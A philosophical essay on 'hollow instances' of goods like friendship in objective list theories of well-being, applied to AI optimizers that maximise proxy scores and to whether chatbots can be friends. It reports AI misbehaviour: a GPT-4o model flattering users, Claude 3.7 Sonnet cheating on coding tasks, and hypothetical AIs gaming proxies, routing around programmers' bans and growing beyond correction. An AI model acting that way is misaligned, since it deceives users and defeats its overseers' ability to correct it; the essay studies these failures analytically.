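# Hollow instances of friendship, knowledge and play in lists of human goods

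## What is a hollow instance of a listed good?

Well-being is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Objective list theorists hold that it consists of several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, which are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Each listed good covers many cases, and some are worth very little. A hollow instance of a listed good is a case that fits the wording of the item, or the measure someone uses for it, but has little or none of its value.

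Suppose a woman has fifty simulated companions that remember her birthday and ask about her day but feel nothing for her or anyone else. She has memorised a million digits of pi. She spends her evenings playing a game she cannot lose, because the software weakens her opponents whenever she falls behind. If someone scored lives for friendship, knowledge and play by counting companions, facts memorised and hours spent in games, hers would score near the top. Yet hardly anyone would want this life for their daughter. Friendship, knowledge and play still seem to be the right goods to choose, since a life with plenty of them sounds like a good one.

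### Why some philosophers favour lists

Hedonism, one of the two main rivals to objective list theory, holds that well-being consists in pleasure minus pain. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, tests this view on an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. For a hedonist, the mistake does not reduce her well-being, because her life felt the same to her as it would have if she had been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* presents Robert Nozick's experience machine, which extends the point to a whole life, as the most serious objection to hedonism. The machine would give its user the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace while she did neither, and Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake.

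Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. They can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since a person who wants to write a novel wants more than the feeling of writing one. They have trouble with strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. A desire theorist has to accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, and some do.

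Both stories illustrate hollow goods. The machine supplies things that look like achievements but are not, and the grass-counter gets a real result that is worth almost nothing. List theorists reject hedonism and desire theories partly because they imply that such lives are good. But a list that only names the goods, without qualifying them, has the same problem with the grass-counter. When she finishes, she knows how many blades there are and has achieved what she set out to do, so she gets credit for both knowledge and achievement.

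Hollow instances won't trouble a convinced hedonist, who thinks the woman with fifty companions is doing well if she enjoys herself. The problem arises for people who think friendship is worth something beyond the pleasure it brings.

### From the list to the life

The lists vary a good deal. The legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic goods in 1980. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (Tollefsen, 2020) lists them as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Hooker has five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. William Frankena's list is far longer, but he was asking what is good in itself, which is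 a wider question than what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces it in full, from "life, consciousness, and activity" through truth, love, freedom and "adventure and novelty" to "good reputation, honor, esteem, etc."

These lists name types. A type is a kind of thing, and a token is a particular occurrence of it. The word "banana", for example, has three types of letter and six tokens. Friendship is a type. In one of Hooker's examples, Frieda has for decades forgiven and stayed interested in Markus, a moody, self-deluded man, and their friendship is a token. People's lives contain only tokens, so a list theorist needs a rule that leads from the type to the token. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) states the usual rule, that "any event-token that instantiates one of the good-types on the list" benefits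 the person who experiences it.

Philosophers apply the rule literally. Reichlin discusses a case from William Lauinger in which your friend defends you when others belittle you behind your back. This is an instance of friendship, so by the rule you benefit. Lauinger counted this against list theories because the event does not affect you. Reichlin accepts that you benefit, arguing that if your friend had kept silent, others could fairly have concluded that she was only pretending to be your friend.

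Knowing that the first decimal of pi is 1 is a token of knowledge, and so is knowing that the next is 4. By the rule, the woman benefits from each of the million digits she knows. A list theorist can reply that each benefit is tiny, which is probably right. But the rule as stated doesn't specify the size of the benefit, and a tiny benefit multiplied by a million need not be tiny. If the benefits simply add up, some number of digits will outweigh a friendship.

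Hooker takes a partial answer from Thomas Hurka. Each good has diminishing marginal benefit, so the more of it a life already contains, the less a further instance adds. This would limit the value of the later digits and the later companions, but not of the first companion. On Hooker's account, a life with much achievement and no friendship would gain hugely from a single friendship, so a person who mistakes a simulated companion for a friend makes the largest error when they have no real friends.

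Most list theorists also qualify the goods they list. Hooker lists important knowledge, and says that extended, explanatory knowledge is better than narrow, shallow knowledge, though knowing one's own failings can matter more than knowing general truths. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) includes "loving relationships" and "meaningful knowledge" among its examples. Reichlin allows that collecting stamps may be an achievement but denies that counting grass is one, because a goal needs a recognisable place in human life. These qualifications exclude many hollow cases, but a reader can apply them only if she can already tell which knowledge is important and which relationships are loving, and she can't learn that by counting facts and companions.

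Fletcher considers the complaint that the items on his list are themselves disputed. He grants that his theory "awaits the results of philosophical inquiry" into their nature, and points out that hedonists are also waiting for a correct theory of pleasure. This seems a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it is less helpful to someone who has to score lives before the inquiry is over. The inquiry may not produce definitions at all if words like "friendship" leave unforeseen cases unsettled, or if they both describe and praise.

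### Counterfeit and trivial instances

A hollow instance can be counterfeit or trivial. A counterfeit instance resembles the good but is not a case of it. A trivial instance is a real case of the good that is worth almost nothing. The table gives an example of each kind for each of the three goods in the woman's life. The examples of the sleuth and the batting averages come from Hooker.

| Good | Counterfeit instance | Trivial instance |
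|---|---|---|
| Friendship | A man who acts as your friend for the sake of your money | A neighbour with whom you exchange a few sincerely friendly words each winter |
| Knowledge | The sleuth's mistaken certainty that she has solved the case | The batting averages of a team's middling players in one month thirty-three years ago |
| Play | Working through an online game for wages, in order to sell the winnings | Noughts and crosses against an opponent who never blocks |

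A counterfeit is not an instance of the listed good. A man who befriends you for your money is not a friend, so he is not a counterexample to the rule about tokens, and a scorer needs a better test of membership to exclude him. Batting averages are knowledge by any ordinary standard, so the question is how much they count. No test of membership will exclude them unless it also measures their worth.

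Counterfeit and trivial instances also differ in how easily the person can notice them. A counterfeit usually depends on a fact she cannot see, such as a motive or an error, and she may die without learning of it, as the sleuth did. Triviality tends to be obvious, and someone who memorises digits of pi, for example, can know that they are not worth much.

Whether an instance of a good is trivial or counterfeit depends on how the good is defined. In 1980 Finnis described play as performance with no point beyond itself, enjoyed for its own sake. By that description the woman's unlosable game is play, though a trivial instance of it. In 2011 he kept play on his list but gave what he considered a more accurate description, "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake". If nothing in the game can be done well or badly, it is counterfeit play by this second description. Tollefsen might still count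 it as play, since he finds rudimentary excellence even in a child's tea with an imaginary friend.

A hollow instance of one good can still have some value. Hooker argues that innocent pleasure adds to well-being even when its source is trivial or rests on a mistake. On his view, the woman gains pleasure from her companions if she enjoys them. She does not gain friendship, so a scorer who credits her with both overcounts the goods in her life.

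### Missing goods and mismeasured goods

The more familiar worry about lists concerns what they leave out. A list is supposed to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you can refute the claim that well-being consists only in friendship and pleasure by showing that knowledge also makes people better off. More generally, the omission objection is that any finite list of goods may leave out something that matters.

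List theorists disagree about which goods to include, which gives the objection some force. Fletcher leaves out knowledge, and suggests that when it seems to benefit someone, the real benefit is achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Hooker leaves out living a morally good life, while Fletcher includes virtue. Play is on Finnis's list but not on Fletcher's or Hooker's. Reichlin names it among the disputed items and says experience may justify additions to his own list. Even Frankena's inventory has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "conspicuous omission", the value that some people find in wilderness or in animal species. Frankena ends his list with "etc.", conceding that there may be others. The Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, reproduces the list, including the "etc.", as *William Frankena's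 list of terminal values*.

To find goods missing from a list, Fletcher asks us to imagine two people with identical bundles of goods and then to give one of them a further candidate good. If their lives no longer seem equally good, he considers this defeasible evidence that the candidate belongs on the list. This method works well for finding missing types of good, but it is much less likely to reveal hollow instances of a good, because anyone who imagines adding a friendship to a life will normally imagine a decent one.

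Broad headings also help prevent omissions from a list. Frankena did not list communion with God separately because he thought it fell under knowledge and love. But a heading broad enough to cover everything valuable of its kind will usually also cover much that is not valuable, and his phrase "knowledge and true opinions of various kinds" leaves open which kinds he meant.

Some simple notation separates the two ways in which a list can fail. Suppose that the true value of a life, V, is a weighted sum of n goods:

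V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g₁ might be the amount of genuine friendship in the life, and w₁ how much friendship matters. A person who scores lives has a list of only k of these goods, and in place of each good g she has a measure m, such as a count of companions. Her score, S, is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Subtracting the score from the true value gives the error:

V − S = [wₖ₊₁gₖ₊₁ + … + wₙgₙ] + [w₁(g₁ − m₁) + … + wₖ(gₖ − mₖ)]

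The left-hand bracket contains the goods missing from the list, and it is empty when k equals n. The right-hand bracket contains the difference between each listed good and its measure, and hollow instances cause harm through this difference.

The sum is a simplification. If the goods have diminishing marginal benefit, each term would become a curve. Fletcher also leaves open the goods' relative weights and whether a good life requires a minimum of some of them. His list covers only what makes a life better, so a full account would need terms for what makes it worse. Even with these complications, leaving out a good would still differ from mismeasuring one.

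The error can be large. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and play are the only goods, that each has a weight of 1, and that each is measured from 0 to 10. The woman with fifty companions gets 10 on each measure, for a score of 30. Her neighbour, a nurse with two close friends and a weekly football match, gets 2 for the number of her friends, 1 for facts remembered and 3 for hours of play, for a score of 6. Now suppose that the genuine amounts of friendship, knowledge and play are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the woman and 8, 6 and 5 for the nurse (the figures are only illustrative). The true values are then 0.3 and 19, so the scores rank the two lives in the wrong order even though no good is missing from the list.

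Adding a fourth good would not correct the ranking if its measure were as easy to satisfy as the other three. The remaining question is how far anyone can shrink the right-hand bracket once the left-hand one is empty. This matters most when an optimizer, a system that searches many possible actions for the one that scores highest, uses S as its score, because hollow instances are often the easiest way to raise a measure.

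## Why would a powerful optimizer produce hollow instances?

Suppose an optimizer has a budget of 1,000 to supply a lonely man with friendship. A genuine friendship costs 100, mostly for introductions, travel and years of evenings together, and the scorer gives it 1. A simulated companion costs 1, and the scorer gives it 0.6 because it remembers what he tells it and answers at any hour, which fits much of her description of a friend. With these made-up figures, the budget buys either ten genuine friendships, for a total score of 10, or a thousand companions, for a total score of 600.

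The optimizer buys the companions because it spends the whole budget on whatever brings the most points per unit of cost, and a companion brings 0.6 per unit while a friendship brings 0.01. The scorer ranked the genuine friendship higher, but it costs a hundred times as much, so she would have had to score the companion below 0.01 to change the purchase. Even if she had considered companions nearly worthless and scored them at 0.02, a thousand of them would bring 20 points, while the ten friendships available for the same budget would bring 10.

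If nobody had invented simulated companions, the same optimizer with the same scores would have produced ten genuine friendships, and anyone testing it would have been pleased with the result.

### What happens to the features nobody scored

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a general reason to expect this. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". One such variable might be how much the friend cares about the man. Caring takes a person with time to spare, and if the score doesn't measure it, any resources used for it are taken from something the score does measure.

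*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. She gives a robot a score that depends on only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the score will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering one of them slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

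Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, meaningful interactions, variety and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only revenue and meaningful interactions, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

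The loss in this example is moderate. Two more conditions must hold for it to grow without limit. Going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think the first condition is natural where each attribute matters less the more of it there is.

The theorem assumes that the robot measures the attributes in its score correctly, so taken literally it concerns goods missing from a list. It also applies to hollow instances if the attributes are features of a single friendship. If the score includes memory and availability, but not whether the friend cares or has a life of her own to share, the robot will push the omitted features to their minimum, leaving a chatbot.

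According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Russell's claim is likely to be true when a system maximises some of its variables and so pushes them to unusual values, but it is less obvious when the variables only need to take plausible values. An optimizer that had to find the man one friend of an ordinary kind, at an ordinary price, would have less reason to leave out parts of the friendship.

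One remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing anything its score leaves out. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where any rise in the score is a real gain as long as the unmentioned attributes stay constant. They concede that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to hold constant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly wrote in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that nobody knew of a formal definition of "low impact" AI with plausibly the right meaning. He also pointed out that a case can be extreme without having a large effect on the world. This seems to me the more serious obstacle to preventing hollow instances.

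A rule against side effects would not stop an optimizer from giving a friendless man a thousand chatbots, because chatbots on a server disturb very little and the man is as friendless as he was before.

### The maximum lies at an edge

Yudkowsky's main concern is that when someone writes a score that seems to favour an ordinary outcome X, the outcome with the highest score may be "a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all". He calls this edge instantiation, and the two possibilities roughly match trivial and counterfeit instances. His best-known example, from a dispute with Bill Hibbard about training AI to make people smile, is a universe full of microscopic smiling faces. The plan that produces the most smiles makes each one as small as possible. Similarly, the friendship optimizer makes more friends by using fewer resources on each.

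A maximiser systematically picks odd cases of friendship because an ordinary friendship, with its train fares and forgotten birthdays, rarely scores highest on any simple measure. Ambiguity alone would not have this effect. If "friend" covered a wide range of cases and a system picked one at random, it would usually pick an ordinary one.

Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises Bostrom's example, in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls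 those muscles. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

Bostrom accepts that a powerful optimizer might know what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, and it takes the programmers' intentions into account only so far as doing so helps it achieve that goal.

A list of several goods may have the same problems as a single goal such as happiness, even though it looks safer. Bostrom (2014) says in *Superintelligence* that similar issues would arise for justice, freedom or self-development, and the same seems true of friendship. An optimizer told to maximize happiness might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains, and one told to maximize friendship might give people chatbots instead of friends.

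### Banning the bad cases one at a time

The obvious fix is to ban companions that have no minds. Suppose the next best purchase is a minimal mind built to adore its owner, which costs 5 and scores 0.8. The budget covers 200 of them, for 160 points, still sixteen times the score of ten genuine friendships. The ban may even have made matters worse, because there are now 200 beings whose welfare the score doesn't include.

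Suppose she bans these too, and an agency will send actors to visit the man for 20 each. If each actor scores 0.7, the budget pays for fifty of them, who score 35 points in total. Genuine friendship gives the highest total only if she has banned every substitute that scores more than 0.01 per unit of cost.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, names this pattern and illustrates it with a story. An AI whose goal is human happiness starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts designing a new one. They penalise any forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans in turn to build a separate machine to do it, to pay humans to do it, and to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After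 one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The replacement tends to resemble the banned plan because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored highly. A plan that differs from it just enough to escape the ban is likely to keep most of the features that earned the score.

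Patches work in some settings. In Arbital's example of noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square to be sure that none is a disguised centre. Chess has too many possibilities to check, but its rules define winning, so the programmer doesn't need a string of patches to define it. Friendship can be imitated in countless ways, and there is no rule like checkmate for deciding whether someone has a friend.

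Arbital therefore recommends that an AI take only approved kinds of action, rather than any action its programmers have not yet banned. In the lonely man's case, someone has to describe which kinds of friendship are approved.

### Why a perfect definition does not suffice

Suppose the philosophical inquiry Fletcher is waiting for produces a definition that covers every genuine friendship and nothing else. Chatbots, adoring minds and actors now score 0, and each genuine friendship scores 1. The slightest friendship that meets the definition is a weekly chat at a bus stop with someone who is sincerely glad to see the man, and arranging one takes 20 units of resources. The optimizer arranges fifty of these instead of ten deep friendships, and scores 50 instead of 10. All fifty friendships are genuine, but none is close enough for him to call that friend when his mother dies.

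The definition has excluded the counterfeits and left the trivial instances, so the scorer also has to grade friendships by quality. If a friendship costs c and scores q, the budget buys 1000/c of them:

Total score = (1000 / c) × q

The optimizer picks the kind of friendship with the highest ratio of q to c. A deep friendship takes five times the resources of a slight one, so it has to score more than five times as much to be chosen. Suppose the same resources can produce ten deep friendships or fifty slight ones, and each deep one scores 1. If each slight one scores 0.15, the fifty total 7.5 and the optimizer chooses the deep ones, which total 10. If each slight one scores 0.3, the fifty total 15 and the optimizer chooses them, even though a deep friendship still scores more than three times as much as a slight one.

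The scorer therefore needs ratios between friendships of every depth, not just a ranking, because a friendship that takes 60 units of resources will beat the deep one if it scores more than 0.6. Few people could say whether their oldest friend is worth four bus-stop acquaintances or six. She also needs a way to measure depth. If she counts the secrets two people have told each other, the optimizer can arrange for strangers at the bus stop to trade secrets.

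Most people want a few close friends and a larger number of casual ones. If the score just adds up the value of each friendship, an optimizer will not produce this mixture unless the two kinds tie, because it will put all its resources into the kind that gives the most value per unit of resources. A mixture requires the value of each friendship to depend on which others the person already has.

Hurka's diminishing marginal benefit does this, but the result depends on how the scorer applies it. If she applies it to the friendship total, so that each extra point is worth less than the last, the original optimizer will still prefer 600 points to 10. If she applies it friend by friend, so that each counts for half as much as the one before, ten genuine friendships come to almost 2 points and a thousand companions to only 1.2. The optimizer will then choose the genuine friendships if it can spend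 its budget only on friendship. If it can also spend on knowledge and play, it may still buy the man a companion for 1 instead of a friend for 100, which loses 0.4 of a point on his first friend but leaves 99 to spend elsewhere.

### Asking for less

A satisficing system, which looks for a result that is good enough rather than the best possible, could still produce hollow instances. Suppose the scorer sets a target of 10 points and gives no credit beyond it. Ten genuine friendships meet the target at a cost of 1,000, and seventeen chatbot companions meet it with 10.2 points at a cost of 17. The target doesn't favour either plan, so the choice depends on how the system generates plans. Yudkowsky warns that a bias in a single stage, such as a planning routine that conserves disk space, is enough to determine the choice. If any stage favours cheap plans, the man gets seventeen chatbots, which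 is less wasteful than a thousand but leaves him just as lonely.

A target may not limit the scale of what an optimizer does either. Yudkowsky imagines a system that gets full marks for putting at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. It builds helpers that keep refilling the cauldron because they raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI that has to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to make more. Telling it to stop at 95% certainty would remove that reason, but Bostrom says it might still reach 95% by a method no human would have chosen.

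In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed telling a system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that this instruction has no perverse interpretation, and that a system unable to understand its second half would not understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a reasonable reply to stories of catastrophe, but it is less helpful in the case of the lonely man, because his seventeen chatbots don't prevent the world from going on as usual.

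Limited optimization would restrict the system's search to solutions people find unremarkable. If the system copied the ways people ordinarily make friends, it would mostly produce ordinary friendships, at least until companions became an ordinary way to have company. Yudkowsky accepts that this would remove the systematic drive towards extremes, leaving ambiguity as a severe but separate problem. In 2016 he considered it unsolved.

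He and Nate Soares are still pessimistic in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that training an AI not to try too hard would produce a superficial fix, which would fail once developers pushed the system to do something as difficult as curing cancer. A lazy AI might also find that building a harder-working one is the easiest way to finish a job. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the same site, they conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". These predictions concern systems far more capable than the friendship optimizer, and they rest on analogies and general lessons from past research, not on an experiment.

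### Do trained systems maximise anything?

Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs do better on some measure, such as matching examples. They do not give the system a list of goods with assigned values and tell it to maximise the total. A commenter named Paul raised a related objection under Arbital's entry. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X minus some improvised penalties, because the design looks doomed. He argued that someone who wants a thing she cannot define has to build a system that does not maximise a definition. The entry's author replied that even the designs Paul preferred would probably take the maximum of something at some point.

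Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a broader case against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published that November. They dispute the book's claim that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and argue that "you do get what you train for". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans in ways nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network. They think a human upbringing is a closer parallel, since a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to agree.

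Barnett and colleagues' essay is about motives and does not discuss maximisers directly, but it bears on hollow instances. If training passes on human attitudes, a system trained on what people say and do about friendship should share their low opinion of a thousand chatbots as friends. Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human and rare. They say the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 came from developers releasing models, noticing problems and patching them.

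The main answer is that getting what you train for isn't reassuring if you train for a proxy. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users because flattery earned their approval. Barnett and colleagues themselves list sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, among the most plausible future risks. Both involve hollow instances. A flatterer offers the pleasant part of a friend's support without the honesty, and a model that cheats on a coding task, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly did, produces a program that only appears to work.

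Trained systems were finding such solutions long before language models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Another commenter there questions how much control gradient descent gives, since it reaches every parameter but only through a fairly simple measure of success that engineers choose largely by trial and error.

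Barnett and colleagues have a better case on patching, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model partly supports them. If a person keeps revising the score to cover whatever she cares about most at the time, each step can leave her better off. This improvement is guaranteed only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with her reactions, and never prevents her from revising the score. She must also know how much she cares about each attribute in the current state of the world. Developers will find a counterfeit friendship harder to notice than a plan to hand out heroin, because a man who is happy with his companion has no reason to complain and may rate it highly.

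Mechanize's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about whether AI will kill everyone, and hollow instances require much less than that. The friendship optimizer only compared the prices and scores of a few purchases, which a person could do by hand. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one users return to most often is also searching for the highest score, whatever happens inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to do this vigorously, since a firm in a competitive industry will not want its AI to be lazy about maximising "user engagement and attachment".

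## Can a simulated companion be a friend?

The friendship optimizer bought a thousand chatbots, so its scorer needed a description of friendship that excluded them. Most philosophers who have tried to describe friendship start with Aristotle, who sorted friendships by why the friends love each other. Tennis partners may be friends because they enjoy each other's company, business contacts because they are useful to each other, and the best friends because each admires the other's character. Aristotle also required friends to wish each other well and to know that they do.

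### What friendship requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, almost every modern account requires friends to care about each other for the other's own sake. A friend is glad when you succeed and upset when you fail, and she normally helps you without an ulterior motive. The caring has to be mutual, so you can't be friends with someone who has never heard of you, even if you love her.

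Friends also do things together, partly for the sake of doing them together. If you help a neighbour build his fence only so that he will paint your house, you have made a bargain that would be just as good with someone you disliked.

Philosophers disagree most about intimacy. Laurence Thomas thinks it comes from telling a friend things you would tell hardly anyone else. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett think secrets matter less than letting a friend direct and interpret you, and so change you. For example, you go to an opera because your friend loves opera, and you come to like it yourself. Or she admires your tenacity, which you had never noticed, and you begin to see yourself as tenacious.

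A relationship can lack most of this intimacy and still be a friendship, though usually a trivial one. The man and his acquaintance at the bus stop share no secrets and hardly change each other, but each is sincerely glad to see the other. If one of them cared nothing for the other, they would not be friends at all, because a friendship without care is counterfeit.

### The deceived businessman

A person can be wrong for a lifetime about whether others care. The standard example comes from Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998), and Weijers (2017) presents it as a comparison between two businessmen. Both die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving business and the respect of their community. One is right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about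 to go bankrupt.

People usually say they would prefer the life without the deception, although both lives felt equally happy. Philosophers often cite this preference as evidence against hedonism. In *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, Weijers argues that structural problems make the comparison unreliable evidence about well-being. Some caution seems right, because the story gives one man several misfortunes, and readers may find it hard to forget the ruin he only just escaped by dying.

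The example also supports the more modest claim that someone can feel he has friends and have none. The deceived man felt loved but was not. Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, asks whether well-being includes anything beyond a person's own mental states. The modest claim does not depend on the answer, so even a hedonist can accept it.

### Friends who never meet

Philosophers were debating online friendship before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. In *Unreal Friends?*, Cocking and Matthews (2000) claimed that close friendship is psychologically impossible between people who have only exchanged emails and chat-room messages. They set aside liars and assumed that both people sincerely wanted to be friends.

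Their reason was that friends learn about each other from things neither of them chooses to reveal. One of their examples is a man with three deadlocks on his front door, who thinks they are an ordinary precaution. He won't confess in an email to being paranoid about his safety, because he doesn't know that he is. A friend who visits will see him fussing over the locks and may help him recognize his paranoia. A friend who notices your jealousy at a party can also distract you with small talk, even though you would never have admitted it.

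Correspondents could try to make up for this by reporting their faults. Cocking and Matthews reply that nobody can report a trait he doesn't know he has, and that reporting the traits he does know about would distort them. Suppose your friend makes an overly sarcastic remark. You roll your eyes, she blushes, and you smirk at your small victory. If each of you had to describe these reactions in writing, the playfulness would be lost.

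Aristotelian critics of online friendship make the weaker claim that such friendships exist but can't be of the best kind, because people choose when to log on and what to mention, and so end up admiring only some of each other's qualities. Defenders reply that people also hide things face to face, where conversation is often hasty and insincere, and that writing from a distance may give someone the courage to be candid and the time to be precise. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay published by the IEET, also mentions that people who can't see each other's ethnic or social background may meet on more equal terms.

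Cocking and Matthews are right that text leaves out a lot, but "impossible" seems too strong, since people also reveal things unintentionally in writing. If a correspondent always answers at four in the morning, or changes the subject whenever you mention his brother, you learn something he did not choose to tell you. Cocking and Matthews left open whether people could become friends by video.

Their objection applies only partly to machines. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) describes AI systems that classify a user's emotional state from the pitch, volume and speed of his speech. Such a system could respond to a tremor in the lonely man's voice that a pen friend would never hear. The defenders' point about candour also applies, perhaps more strongly, because he has less reason to be embarrassed in front of a machine.

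But the debate about online friendship assumed that the people at each end could care about each other. Cocking and Matthews asked whether two such people could get to know each other through a keyboard, which a better connection would make easier. If the lonely man's companion has no mind, a better connection won't help him, because the companion has no hidden character to discover.

### The case for robot friends

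Danaher's essay includes the story of Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot destroyed on a battlefield in Iraq. The soldiers who had worked with Boomer felt they owed it a military funeral, and they gave it one with a 21-gun salute and two medals. Their attachment was obviously real, but it was one-sided.

Danaher names four conditions for the best kind of friendship. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and meet in varied circumstances. Critics say that robots fail all four, chiefly because they have no inner lives and their manufacturers design them to look as if they care. Danaher replies that robots may have inner lives one day, and that it may not matter if they never do. He argues that we can't observe our human friends' inner lives either and can judge them only by their behavior, so once robots behave as well as human friends,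 we will be able to form the best kind of friendship with them.

In that 2017 essay, he thought robots did not yet perform well enough. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argued that robots can plausibly be considered friends of this kind. Most researchers deny this of current and foreseeable robots, according to *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*. But chatbots have become far better at conversation since then, so critics now have to explain why a good performance isn't enough.

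The case of the deceived businessman seems to provide an explanation, because his family's performance convinced him until he died. Danaher could reply that his family performed only in front of him. His wife behaved quite differently when he was away, and Danaher asks that all of a robot's behaviour confirm that it cares, which would include behaviour its owner never sees.

This reply deals with the businessman but sets a standard that present chatbots would struggle to meet. The model that plays a devoted friend for one customer can play a sulky teenager for another, and it may turn cold towards the first if the company rewrites its instructions. Human friends can also turn cold, but not usually because a third party has changed them. Lott and Hasselberger describe how, in early 2023, the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, disabled the app's erotic role-play. One distressed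 user compared the change to losing a best friend.

### Is behaviour all we have?

Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that we have more than behaviour to go on. However well an actor plays a man in love, the audience doesn't conclude that he loves the actress, because they know he is acting. In Prvulovich's view, what we know about how chatbots work undermines their performances as evidence of feeling in the same way. We can also argue by analogy that other people probably have feelings, because we know that we have them ourselves and other people are similar enough to us.

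Prvulovich adds that a system that predicts the next fragment of text seems to be made of the wrong materials for feeling. This argument is less convincing, since cells exchanging chemicals don't sound like the right materials either, but the comparison with actors doesn't depend on it. Developers train chatbots on large amounts of human writing, which includes many declarations of affection, so we should expect fluent declarations from a chatbot whether or not it feels anything. Years of kindness from a neighbour with nothing to gain are much better evidence of affection, because people who behave like that are usually fond of you.

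In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher argues that robots can have significant moral status if they behave roughly like other beings that have it. He later explained on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2021), that behaviour is sufficient evidence for whatever mental properties give a being its status. If the same is true of friendship, behaving like a friend is only evidence of being one, and other evidence could outweigh it.

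### Lowering the standard

Danaher also argues that robots can be friends of the lesser kinds, based on pleasure or usefulness, which he thinks don't have to be mutual. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Aristotle, even these friends seem to care about each other for the other's sake. A man might enjoy practicing with a ball machine as much as playing with his tennis partner, but only the partner could be his friend.

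A robot may still be good for friendship without being a friend. In Danaher's example, an elderly person depends on someone close to her for care, which makes it hard for them to treat each other as equals. A robot that took over some of the care could make them better friends.

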